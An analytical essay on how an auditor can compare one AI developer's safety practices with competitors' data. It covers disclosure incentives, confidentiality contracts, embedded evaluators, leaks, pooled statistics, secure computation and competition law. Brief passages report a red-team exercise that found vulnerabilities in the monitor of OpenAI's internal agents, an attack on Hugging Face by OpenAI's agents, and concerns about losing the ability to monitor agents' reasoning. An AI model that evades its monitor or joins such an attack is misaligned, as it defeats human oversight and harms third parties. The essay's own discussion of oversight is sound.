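Insurers have more power, since they can refuse cover or charge more for it. An insurer that covered several developers could require them all to complete the same form. Grossman considers a similar arrangement for products whose quality is hard to verify. The seller guarantees the buyer against an observable event, such as a car breaking down. If the seller offers less than a full guarantee, buyers conclude it is trying to mislead them about quality. Cover for ordinary failures of AI products could work this way. It looks much less promising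 for catastrophic risks, because there is no long record of past losses that insurers could use to set a price. Brundage and colleagues think insurance suits the operational risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models, and report that some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related harms. An insurer would also keep the forms to itself unless the contract allowed it to share them.

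Governments can demand more as customers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that they build audit requirements into their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements for fields such as health and defence. An audit requirement alone wouldn't help D's auditor, who needs the results from D's competitors. A purchasing rule could also require every bidder to publish its answers to a common form. A firm that didn't publish would then get nothing from that buyer. In the example, even the firm at 20 would disclose, because it would lose 15 points but keep 5, and if it stayed silent it would keep none. The rule wouldn't affect developers that don't sell to governments, and a government that badly wants one company's model may grant an exception.

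The auditor can also publish a list of the companies that refused, as the Future of Life Institute does for its survey. The list tells people who might not have known about the request which companies refused, and it can also change how they interpret a refusal. If disclosing loses a firm 15 points, the firm at 40 would keep only 25, so it stays silent as long as the audience gives silent firms the average of 30. If the audience assumed the worst and gave them 20, that firm would do better by disclosing. Only the firm at 20 would then stay silent, and the audience's assumption would be correct.

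That is a good reason to publish the list, but the auditor should not assign the harsh score itself, because a company with a valuable secret may refuse for the same reason as the firm at 100 in the earlier example. The list should record only each request and reply. This also protects the auditor, since Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may fear lawsuits from companies that dispute their findings. The list also puts less pressure on firms if nearly all of them refuse. E and F stand out because the other three firms replied, but if only A had replied, the other four could reasonably have told their customers that refusing was normal.

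## Confidentiality terms between auditor, client and competitor

A competitor that is willing to help may still refuse if its records could reach the client. The client pays the auditor and expects a report, and perhaps access to the working papers (the notes and evidence behind the report). The competitor will hand over its test reports only if the auditor keeps them from the client. An auditor that signs both contracts without checking one against the other could end up required to give the client documents it has promised the competitor to withhold.

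OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) shows how easily this could happen. It quotes OpenAI's agreements with outside testers, which treat whatever a tester produces as OpenAI's confidential information. They also allow for OpenAI to own that work and license it back to the tester. If an auditor on these terms copied C's figures into its analysis, OpenAI might have a right to them. The agreements make an exception for information from third parties, but only if they supplied it "without restriction", and C would certainly impose restrictions. OpenAI wrote these terms for tests of its own models, so it had little reason to think about comparators.

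The auditor should therefore agree with D on how comparator data will be handled before asking anyone else for it. The auditor also needs D's permission to show C the relevant clauses, because a client may treat the contract itself as confidential, as OpenAI does.

### Matching the two contracts

Each promise to C needs a matching clause in D's contract. In the invented example, the terms might look like this.

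| Term | What the auditor promises C | What D accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | It will use C's data only to test D's claim about outside testing | D cannot ask for any other use of the data |
| Named staff | Only two named people will read C's records | The auditor's team at D may not know what those two read |
| Separate storage | It will keep C's data on its own systems | D has no right to inspect those systems |
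| No client access | D will receive findings, but not C's answers or documents | D gives up any claim to working papers about C |
| Review | C can correct facts about itself and ask the auditor to remove secrets, but cannot change the conclusions | D has the same rights over facts about D, and no more |
| Retention and deletion | It will delete C's documents six months after publication | D cannot require the auditor to keep them longer |
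| Legal demands | It will tell C about any demand for the data, unless the law forbids this | D will not seek C's data in a dispute with the auditor |

The permitted-use term also stops an auditor from reusing what it learned on an earlier job. OpenAI's testers may use its confidential information only to perform services for OpenAI, so a firm that tested OpenAI's models last year could not use the private results to grade Anthropic this year. An auditor can more easily reuse evidence across projects for the same company. Anthropic had shared some of the non-public evidence behind its February 2026 Risk Report with METR in other collaborations, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

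METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how METR limits what its staff know. Only the researchers working directly on an unreleased model know about it, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even among themselves. METR also rehearses awkward questions with new staff and keeps a log of slips and near-misses. Comparing two companies makes this separation harder, because somebody has to see both sets of figures. The two people who read C's records could give their colleagues only a count, a date and an evidence grade.

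An auditor working in the client's offices needs to take particular care over where it stores C's data. Anthropic has issued laptops to the METR staff embedded there, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, and companies can often monitor the machines they issue. C's data should never be on a computer that D controls. The auditor's own systems may also be vulnerable. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

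Even if D never sees C's documents, the findings can reveal C's data. If the auditor compared D with C alone and reported that D came second, D would know that C's share was above D's own 80%. "Second of four" reveals less, although even an average can expose one company's data when few contribute. METR lets its staff say that one lab's model outperformed another's in its tests. But outside official communications, it asks them not to say that no lab has anything close to a given ability, because staff who have seen unreleased models could reveal what those models cannot do. A finding that no rival tests more than D would similarly reveal an upper limit on each rival's testing. Before collecting any data, the auditor should therefore agree with each comparator on how specific the published conclusion can be.

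METR's Frontier Risk Report offers a workable model for the review term. METR (2026) wrote a private report for each of the four companies and let each approve which of its non-public evidence would appear in the public version, but gave none of them editorial control. OpenAI's 2025 terms went further, requiring testers to get its written approval before publishing research from the work. If C had that power, it could block D's audit report until the auditor softened an unflattering sentence. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asked readers not to regard its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as audits and said that non-disclosure agreements had covered all of it.

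Deletion protects C but makes the audit harder to check. If D disputes its ranking a year later, the auditor will need a record of what it saw. C could keep the originals for an agreed period while the auditor keeps its notes and a hash of each file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file.

An auditor cannot promise to withhold data if a court orders its disclosure. OpenAI's terms allow a recipient to obey a legal order, provided it tries to limit the disclosure and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. C should want the same protection, because such demands are realistic. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general calls 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and lawyers in a case like that might well ask for an evaluator's files. A regulator that obtained them would usually have confidentiality duties of its own,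 but a private opponent might have none unless the court imposed them.

### Trade secrets and dangerous details

Companies insist on strict terms partly because they could otherwise lose legal protection. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret only if it has economic value because others don't know it, and its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. European Union law has a similar test. Suppose company C gave its testers' techniques to the auditor of its competitor D without a confidentiality agreement. A competitor that later copied them could argue that C hadn't taken reasonable measures, and C might lose trade secret protection against everyone. C's lawyers may therefore reject a loose contract even if they trust the auditor.

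The same concern affects how long the duty of confidentiality lasts. Under one of OpenAI's agreements, the duty ends after two years for ordinary information, but a trade secret stays protected for as long as it remains one. An auditor who wants a fixed end date can ask C to redact its techniques first, since the auditor does not need them to count the tests.

The owner of a trade secret can agree to release it, but some safety details are dangerous to publish even with the owner's permission. In October 2026, METR published an account of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, attacked the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, as METR had earlier in a similar exercise at Anthropic. A full description of an unfixed vulnerability could help an intruder, or an agent that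 read it, evade the monitor. Publishing prompts that defeat a biological-weapons filter, or plans of the defences around model weights, is dangerous for a similar reason.

A comparison can usually omit such details. The auditor can report that outsiders found serious vulnerabilities and how long the company took to fix them. The harder case is when the auditor finds a jailbreak in C's records that probably works on D's models too. The auditor would then know that D, its client, is probably exposed, but would have promised C not to say so. The contract with C should cover this case, perhaps by giving C a fixed number of days to warn other developers and allowing the auditor to warn them if C does not.

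### The dispute over embedded evaluators

Contracts with embedded evaluators, who see far more than D's auditor would ask C to show, became the subject of a public argument in the autumn of 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish.

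The companies worried that embedded evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. One of Reuters' sources said the measures under discussion included having company employees observe the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. But it confirmed part of the story by saying it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, which is a lighter form of control than the written approval in its 2025 contracts.

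After talks with METR, Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees would have access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR needs no prior approval to publish, but CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture among the material Anthropic can redact. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Other evaluators get less under the three tiers Anthropic is creating, and those in the lowest, such as SecureBio, still need its permission to publish.

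OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with its four assessors, including METR, are narrower. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, says that Apollo Research, for example, cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

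Critics compared this with the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the research teams. That is a serious weakness when the assessor is judging OpenAI, but a comparator can more reasonably ask to approve named readers, provided it cannot keep rejecting people until the audit runs out of time.

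### Whether evaluators should work at two labs

The accounts of Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements do not make clear whether the ban on simultaneous work survived. METR has agreements with both companies, so they have evidently not excluded a whole organisation for working with a competitor, but they could still exclude individuals.

Banning individual evaluators from working on both companies would weaken comparison because nobody would see both companies' practices first-hand. One evaluator might describe Anthropic's code review as strict, and another might use the same word for something looser at OpenAI. Their organisation could reduce this inconsistency with common forms and definitions, but an experienced person who had watched both would notice things the forms didn't cover.

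It would also require many staff. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). If it placed a separate team of six at each of four developers, it would need 24 people, or about half its staff. A ban on whole organisations would be much worse, since each developer would then have a different evaluator with different methods. Such a ban could also rule out embedded work as part of joint exercises like the Frontier Risk Report, which METR tentatively planned to repeat in late 2026.

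Confidential information can leak even if every evaluator is honest. Someone who has seen an unreleased training method at one company cannot forget it at the next, and may give it away by asking an unusually well-informed question. The financial stakes are high, and Reuters' sources said both companies shared this worry. But Reuters reported no case of an evaluator carrying secrets from one lab to another.

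The proposed ban also does little about people who change jobs. An evaluator could finish at Anthropic on Friday and start at OpenAI on Monday without ever working for both at once. A waiting period would prevent such immediate moves. Brundage and colleagues recommend one for people who move between audit and industry jobs, though they do not specify a length in their summary. For an evaluator moving between labs, a few months might be long enough for some secrets to become outdated, but the wait would also leave scarce experts idle or limit them to other work.

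Limiting what evaluators see would hinder comparison less. Anthropic already withholds model architecture from METR, and few comparisons of safety practices depend on it. An auditor could also assign separate staff to each company and let one or two people, with no access to training methods, read the safety findings from both. Some risk would remain, because a description of a safeguard can reveal something about the model it protects, but accepting that risk is better than giving up comparison by people who understand both companies.

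Having the client's employees observe the auditor seems a poor substitute for confidentiality terms. An engineer is less likely to admit that a safety test was rushed while a colleague is taking notes. If the auditor had competitors' data on hand, the observer might also see it.

### Redactions and the evaluators' letter

METR and Redwood had already worked under tight publication terms when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. According to Reuters, the investigators had planned on two days, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third and last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

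OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues wrote on its first page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Some of the visible redactions remove little that readers need. For example, in a passage reproduced in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, where an agent refuses to join the attack, the name of a Hugging Face account is masked, but the agent's view that another agent's uploads were malicious remains.

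This kind of statement would suit comparator data well, because someone who has read a withheld passage can tell other readers whether it matters. METR (2026) went further in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. It read the unredacted text and assessed both the scope of the redactions and the reasons Anthropic gave for them. D's auditor could add a similar note on what C asked it to remove.

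But the statement covers only what OpenAI removed. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings but acknowledged that, when drafting and redacting, they took into account the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. A comparator has even less reason to invite anyone in, so D's auditor would probably feel that pressure more strongly with C than with D. The auditor should keep the draft it sent to C and a list of every change it made afterwards.

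Evaluators have tried to strengthen their position by agreeing on minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a September 2026 public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access to AI labs and protection from retaliation. On 14 October, METR separately proposed private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", which may explain why evaluators want to negotiate together.

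These conditions suit an audited developer better than a comparator. C is unlikely to grant broad access to an auditor working for D, and an auditor who insisted on it would probably get nothing. Control over findings and openness about redactions should still apply. The auditor also needs protection from retaliation, because C could respond to an unwelcome ranking by closing the accounts the auditor uses to test C's models.

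### When an employee talks without permission

Suppose an employee of F, which ignored the auditor's form, privately sends the auditor a spreadsheet showing that outsiders tested only two of F's ten major releases. The auditor cannot simply enter 20% in the table, even though this looks like the figure it wanted.

The spreadsheet may contain trade secrets, and under US law a person can be liable for acquiring a trade secret while knowing that the source broke a duty to protect it. The auditor could expose itself and possibly D to liability, especially if it had encouraged the employee. The auditor may also be unable to ask F whether the spreadsheet is complete without exposing its source, and an employee with a grievance might have left out a later version. A, B and C, which shared their data under contract, might reasonably wonder whether the auditor would accept leaks about them.

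Whistleblower law offers such an employee limited help. California's SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Neither provision lists an auditor hired by a competitor as a permitted recipient. Other laws may apply, so the employee should speak to a lawyer before sending anything.

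If material arrives anyway, the auditor should stop reading, restrict access to it, take legal advice and keep it from D. It should not ask F a question so specific that F can guess the source. The auditor should still record in F's entry that F did not reply, but it should not publish anything it now has good reason to think false, such as a remark that F probably tests about as much as its rivals.

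Many cases are less clear, because an employee may have permission to speak to an evaluator but not to share everything. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The company accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

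The researchers deny that this was the real reason. Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation, wrote that the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI fired him for raising concerns that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says he never shared the company's intellectual property. The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»* reports that, according to the researchers' letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang warned that other employees who worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

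OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what their letter described, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The statement did not specify the breach. Without the messages or documents in question, an outsider cannot reliably tell which account is right.

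CNBC quoted a post in which Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones. Whoever is right, an engineer at C who read about the case might refuse to talk to D's auditor even after C had agreed to an interview.

It would help if C's contract named the employees who may speak, listed the subjects they may discuss, and promised not to punish anyone for answering within those limits. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo includes part of this. OpenAI approves certain employees in advance, and Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation with others who approach it. But a company that chooses every witness can leave out employees with complaints. Anthropic instead encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. A comparator is unlikely to be that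 open with a rival's auditor, but it could let the auditor pick two or three people from a list of everyone who worked on the tests.

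## Pooling data through an intermediary, and the limits of competition law

Even with the right contract terms, C has to trust an auditor paid by D. Some companies may prefer to give their figures to an intermediary that several developers trust to keep their data confidential and release only the results they have agreed on. The auditor then receives an average or a yes-or-no answer instead of C's records. But an average of three companies' figures can still reveal one company's figure, and competition law limits what rivals may learn about each other even through an intermediary.

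### How an intermediary works

Suppose A, B and C agree to pool their figures on outside testing. They first work out common definitions with the intermediary, perhaps starting from the fields in the auditor's form. The intermediary should make the final decision on each definition, since each company will favour the one that makes its own figures look best.

Each company then submits its counts privately. A reports outside tests of 6 of its 10 major releases, B reports 7 of 10 and C reports 9 of 10. The intermediary checks the counts, perhaps by reading a few randomly chosen test reports. It then releases the average, 73.3%, which the auditor compares with D's 80%. The average is graded as third-party attestation if the intermediary has checked the counts, but remains a private self-report if it has only added them up.

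The auditor could now confirm that D tests a larger share of its releases than these rivals do on average. It could not confirm that D matches the best of them, because C's 90% can't be seen from the average. A claim that no competitor has a better safeguard depends on the highest figure in the pool, but Anthropic's condition that all relevant competitors have strong safety measures depends on the weakest company. The companies should therefore know which claim the auditor is testing before they agree on what to release.

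Some claims can be checked with a yes or no. If the auditor asks whether any contributor tests a larger share than D, the intermediary can answer yes without naming C. But the intermediary should limit the number of such questions, because an auditor who can keep asking whether the highest figure exceeds some threshold can halve the remaining possibilities each time. Seven questions are enough to identify any whole percentage from 0 to 100.

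The choice of intermediary affects how well the pooled data is checked. Companies might be more willing to join a pool run by an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, but that body might hesitate to challenge the members who fund it. An independent evaluator would have less reason to hesitate, provided no single developer supplied most of its income.

### What nuclear plants and airlines share

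American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Roughly every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other operators visits each plant to watch the work and read records. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). It keeps its reports from the public, but at closed meetings it has shown the operators' chief executives how their plants compare. The industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so poorly rated plants pay more.

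The law has helped protect this secrecy. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, could refuse a freedom of information request for reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. The court's test was whether the industry customarily kept such material to itself.

The average American reactor had several unplanned automatic shutdowns a year around 1980, and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the regulator also tightened its rules in those years, and operators gained experience. Peer review could be slow to work. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the regulator closed it in 1987, after learning that operators slept on duty. The public had known nothing of INPO's criticism. An auditor who receives only an average across companies from an AI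 intermediary could likewise miss a company that the intermediary knows is dangerous.

Airlines pool data on a larger scale. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) in 2007. By the mid-2010s, more than 40 airlines had joined, accounting for nearly all American commercial airline flights. They contribute flight-recorder data and voluntary reports from pilots and other staff. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, holds the data and removes identifying details before analysis. An airline can compare its own rate of events such as unstable landing approaches with the group's rate, but cannot see any other airline's. The programme's rules bar the FAA from using the data to punish a contributor, and federal law shields voluntarily submitted safety information from public release.

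The pooled data let analysts find hazards that no single airline would notice, such as approach routes that repeatedly set off terrain warnings in many airlines' cockpits. But someone still has to act on the data. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that FAA data already recorded 85 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

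INPO's method of sending experienced engineers from one operator to inspect another would be hard to copy in AI. When INPO began, most nuclear operators were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers, so a visiting engineer learned little of commercial value. An OpenAI engineer reviewing Anthropic's safeguards might learn a good deal about Anthropic's next model. ASIAS avoids this problem by showing airlines only group results, but it depends on dozens of contributors, and there are only a handful of frontier developers.

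### Why an average can expose one company

An airline that subtracts its own figure from the total of 40 airlines learns only the combined total of the other 39. Pooling hides much less about A, B and C because there are only three of them. Their figures of 60, 70 and 90 add up to 220, which anyone can calculate by multiplying the average by three. A can subtract its own 60 to learn that B and C total 160. If B has published its 70, A then knows that C's figure is 90.

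Even if B has published nothing, A learns that neither rival tests a smaller share than A does. No share can exceed 100%, so if B's and C's shares total 160%, each must be at least 60%.

Rounding the average to the nearest whole number does little to hide C's figure. A published average of 73% means the total is between 217.5 and 220.5, so anyone who knows A's and B's figures can place C between 87.5% and 90.5%. If the intermediary rounds to the nearest ten and publishes 70%, the total could be anywhere from 195 to 225, and C's figure could be anywhere from 65% to 95%. That protects C fairly well, but the auditor can no longer say how far D's 80% is above the average.

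Publishing a range instead of an average may be worse. If the intermediary reports that the figures run from 60% to 90%, B, whose own figure is 70%, can work out both of the other companies' figures, though not which company has which. Broad bands are safer because they reveal less about each company. For example, the intermediary could report that all three companies tested at least half of their releases, which would be enough for an auditor checking whether D's practice is unusual.

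Changes in membership can also reveal a company's figure. If E joins the following year and the others' figures stay the same, a rise in the total from 220 to 270 shows that E tests 50% of its releases. The intermediary could avoid this by waiting until several companies have joined before publishing a new total, but with so few developers that could take a long time.

Statistical agencies sometimes add random noise to published results so that nobody can infer an individual's data from them. In a pool of three, one company's move from 0% to 100% would shift the average by about 33 points. Noise large enough to hide a shift that large would also hide whether D was above or below its rivals.

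### Adding up figures that nobody has seen

A, B and C may not trust any intermediary to see their separate figures. They could instead use a cryptographic method called secure computation, which lets several parties jointly calculate a result without revealing their inputs to each other. In additive secret sharing, one of the simplest forms, each company splits its figure into random-looking numbers called shares and sends each share to a server run by a different organisation.

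The companies do all the arithmetic modulo 1000, keeping only the last three digits, so 1,060 becomes 60. To hide its figure of 60, A picks 200 and 350 at random, then chooses 510 so that the three numbers add up to 1,060. B and C do the same with their own figures.

| Company | Private figure | Share for server 1 | Share for server 2 | Share for server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 200 | 350 | 510 |
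| B | 70 | 400 | 100 | 570 |
| C | 90 | 15 | 800 | 275 |
| Total, modulo 1000 | 220 | 615 | 250 | 355 |

Each server adds up the shares it received and publishes only the total. The three totals, 615, 250 and 355, add up to 1,220, which becomes 220. Dividing by three gives the same average of 73.3%, but no server receives any company's figure.

Even two server operators working together cannot work out A's figure. If the operators of servers 1 and 2 combine A's shares of 200 and 350, they still lack the third share, which could be any number from 0 to 999. Each possible third share gives a different figure for A, so the two known shares fit every figure equally well. All three operators would have to collude to expose A's figure, so the companies should choose organisations that are unlikely to do so, such as a university, an evaluator and a government institute.

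Boston employers used a similar method to measure the gap between men's and women's pay. The Boston Women's Workforce Council, a partnership between the city and local employers, wanted to calculate the gap from real payrolls, but companies were reluctant to hand over their pay data. Computer scientists at Boston University built a web form that added random numbers to each employer's figures. The university received the disguised figures, and the council received the random numbers in encrypted form. Each totaled its own set, and subtracting the council's total from the university's gave the true sum. In 2016, 69 employers with about 112,600 staff took part, and the results showed that women earned 77 cents for every dollar men earned.

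With 69 employers, one that subtracts its own figures from the total learns little about any other. Secure computation hides the inputs during the calculation, but it doesn't prevent this subtraction. A still receives the total of 220 and knows its own 60, so it can work out C's 90 if B's figure is public.

It also cannot detect a false input. If C enters 100 instead of 90, the total rises to 230 and nothing else looks wrong. C could even enter 990, which acts as minus 10 in this arithmetic, and lower the total to 120. Cryptographers can make each company prove that its figure lies between 0 and 100 without revealing it. That would block 990 but not 100, which is within the range.

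An intermediary that reads test reports has a decent chance of catching such a lie, so D's auditor should usually prefer an intermediary to secure computation. The two can work together if each company's own auditor checks the figure and signs it digitally before the company splits it into shares. The servers would then need a way to confirm that the shares match the signed figure, which is possible but adds cost. For three numbers that each company calculates once a year, a trusted person who keeps the records locked up may be the better choice.

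### When competition law forbids an exchange

Even a perfectly secret calculation may break the law, depending on what competitors can learn from its results. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanging information can help companies reach such an agreement or check that everyone is keeping to it. A court can also find an exchange unlawful without any agreement on prices or output, if the exchange itself is likely to weaken competition. Courts usually weigh the exchange's benefits against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. They worry most about current or future information that identifies individual companies, and about markets with few sellers, such as frontier AI.

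Sharing data through an intermediary doesn't remove the competition-law risk. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a lawsuit accusing Atlantic City casino-hotels of fixing room rates through shared software. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived the case, finding it plausible that the hotels had made an unlawful agreement by giving the software company current, non-public prices and occupancy figures. The court gave weight to allegations that each hotel knew its rivals were doing the same and that the hotels largely followed the software's price recommendations. Another appeals court had dismissed a similar case about Las Vegas hotels in 2025, so the law is unsettled.

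A pool on outside testing looks much safer than this. It contains no prices, its figures describe past releases, and it makes no recommendations. But companies can also compete on safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for an agreement with Daimler on cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the agreement. The carmakers could have cleaned the exhaust better than the law required, but used technical meetings to assure each other that none of them would. The Commission did not object to some of their other technical cooperation, such as standardizing the filler neck of the cleaning-fluid tank.

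The intermediary for A, B and C could define an outside test, much as the carmakers standardised the filler neck. But the companies should not use the intermediary to agree that testing 70% of releases is enough. Even without an agreement, C might see an average of 73% and decide to save money by testing less. The auditor can reduce this risk a little by reporting the best contributors' practices alongside the average, where this would not identify them.

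Some safety data also reveals commercial plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats discussions of model capabilities, release timing and training investment as a greater antitrust risk than warnings about vulnerabilities, and recommends that companies define any joint safety work narrowly. The table applies this distinction to data that D's auditor might want.

| Safety data | What it may reveal to a rival | A safer form |
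|---|---|---|
| Outside tests now under way | The likely release date of the next model | Tests of models released at least three months ago |
| The cost of running a safeguard | The company's costs, and so its room to cut prices | A statement that the cost is similar to, lower than or higher than the client's |
| Computing power set aside for safety tests | The company's total capacity and training plans | Whether the tests finished, and what limited them |
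| Capabilities of unreleased models | Future products | Whether a model crossed an agreed threshold, told only to the auditor |
| A jailbreak that works on several models | Very little, once the companies have fixed it | The technical details, sent only to those who need to fix it |

Anthropic's commitment to match a rival's better safeguard applies only if it can do so at similar or lower cost, so applying it means comparing costs, which are sensitive. An auditor could make the comparison and tell Anthropic only which cost is higher. Even that may be sensitive, so the rival's lawyers should agree to the disclosure first.

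### The former safety zone and current guidance

For three decades, American companies had a rule of thumb for exchanging data. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published it in the 1990s for surveys of prices, costs and wages in health care, and lawyers in other industries borrowed it. The agencies would not normally challenge a survey if a third party collected the data, the data was more than three months old, at least five companies contributed to each published statistic, and none accounted for more than 25% of it. The published results also could not allow readers to identify any single company's figures.

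A, B and C would have failed this test because there are only three of them, and adding D would make only four. If E also joined, a simple average would give each company a weight of 20%, which is low enough. But if the intermediary pooled the releases instead, and E had 20 major releases while the others had 10 each, E would account for a third of the total and the pool would fail the test.

The Department of Justice withdrew the rule in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. Officials considered it outdated, partly because modern software can extract useful information from old or combined data. The five-company rule never guaranteed secrecy, since four contributors who shared their figures could work out the fifth's. Five companies is still a reasonable minimum for an auditor designing a pool, but meeting it no longer gives any assurance about what the agencies will do.

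In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Under those guidelines, they would not challenge most collaborations whose participants together held no more than 20% of each affected market, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*. A group of leading AI developers would probably have exceeded that share. The agencies began a public inquiry into replacement guidance in February 2026 and took comments until 24 April. Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance* lists information and data sharing among the possible topics.

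The closest existing guidance in the United States is a 2014 statement on cybersecurity, in which the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A warning about a new jailbreak is similar to that kind of information, but a count of outside tests is less similar because it is used to compare companies rather than to fix a problem.

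The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors have no equivalent of the five-company rule. They treat recent, company-specific information about prices, costs, capacity or future plans as the riskiest to share, and properly combined data as much less risky. They set no fixed age at which data becomes harmless. A single disclosure can break the law, and a company that receives a rival's plans without objecting may find it hard to prove that it ignored them. The guidelines accept an independent third party or a "clean team", a small group that handles sensitive data and takes no part in commercial decisions. The two named readers in the auditor's contract with C could form such a team.

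### The proposed exemption for AI safety cooperation

Developers disagree about whether they need an exemption from competition law to cooperate on safety. In his September 2026 essay calling for slower development, Dario Amodei asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*). By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

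Amodei's essay also led to a lawsuit. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that the plaintiffs date most of the coordination to 12 September, when Amodei published the essay and his rivals endorsed it. A public endorsement is weak evidence of an agreement, since each company could still act independently. But the case gives company lawyers another reason to be wary of anything that looks like coordination, including a data pool.

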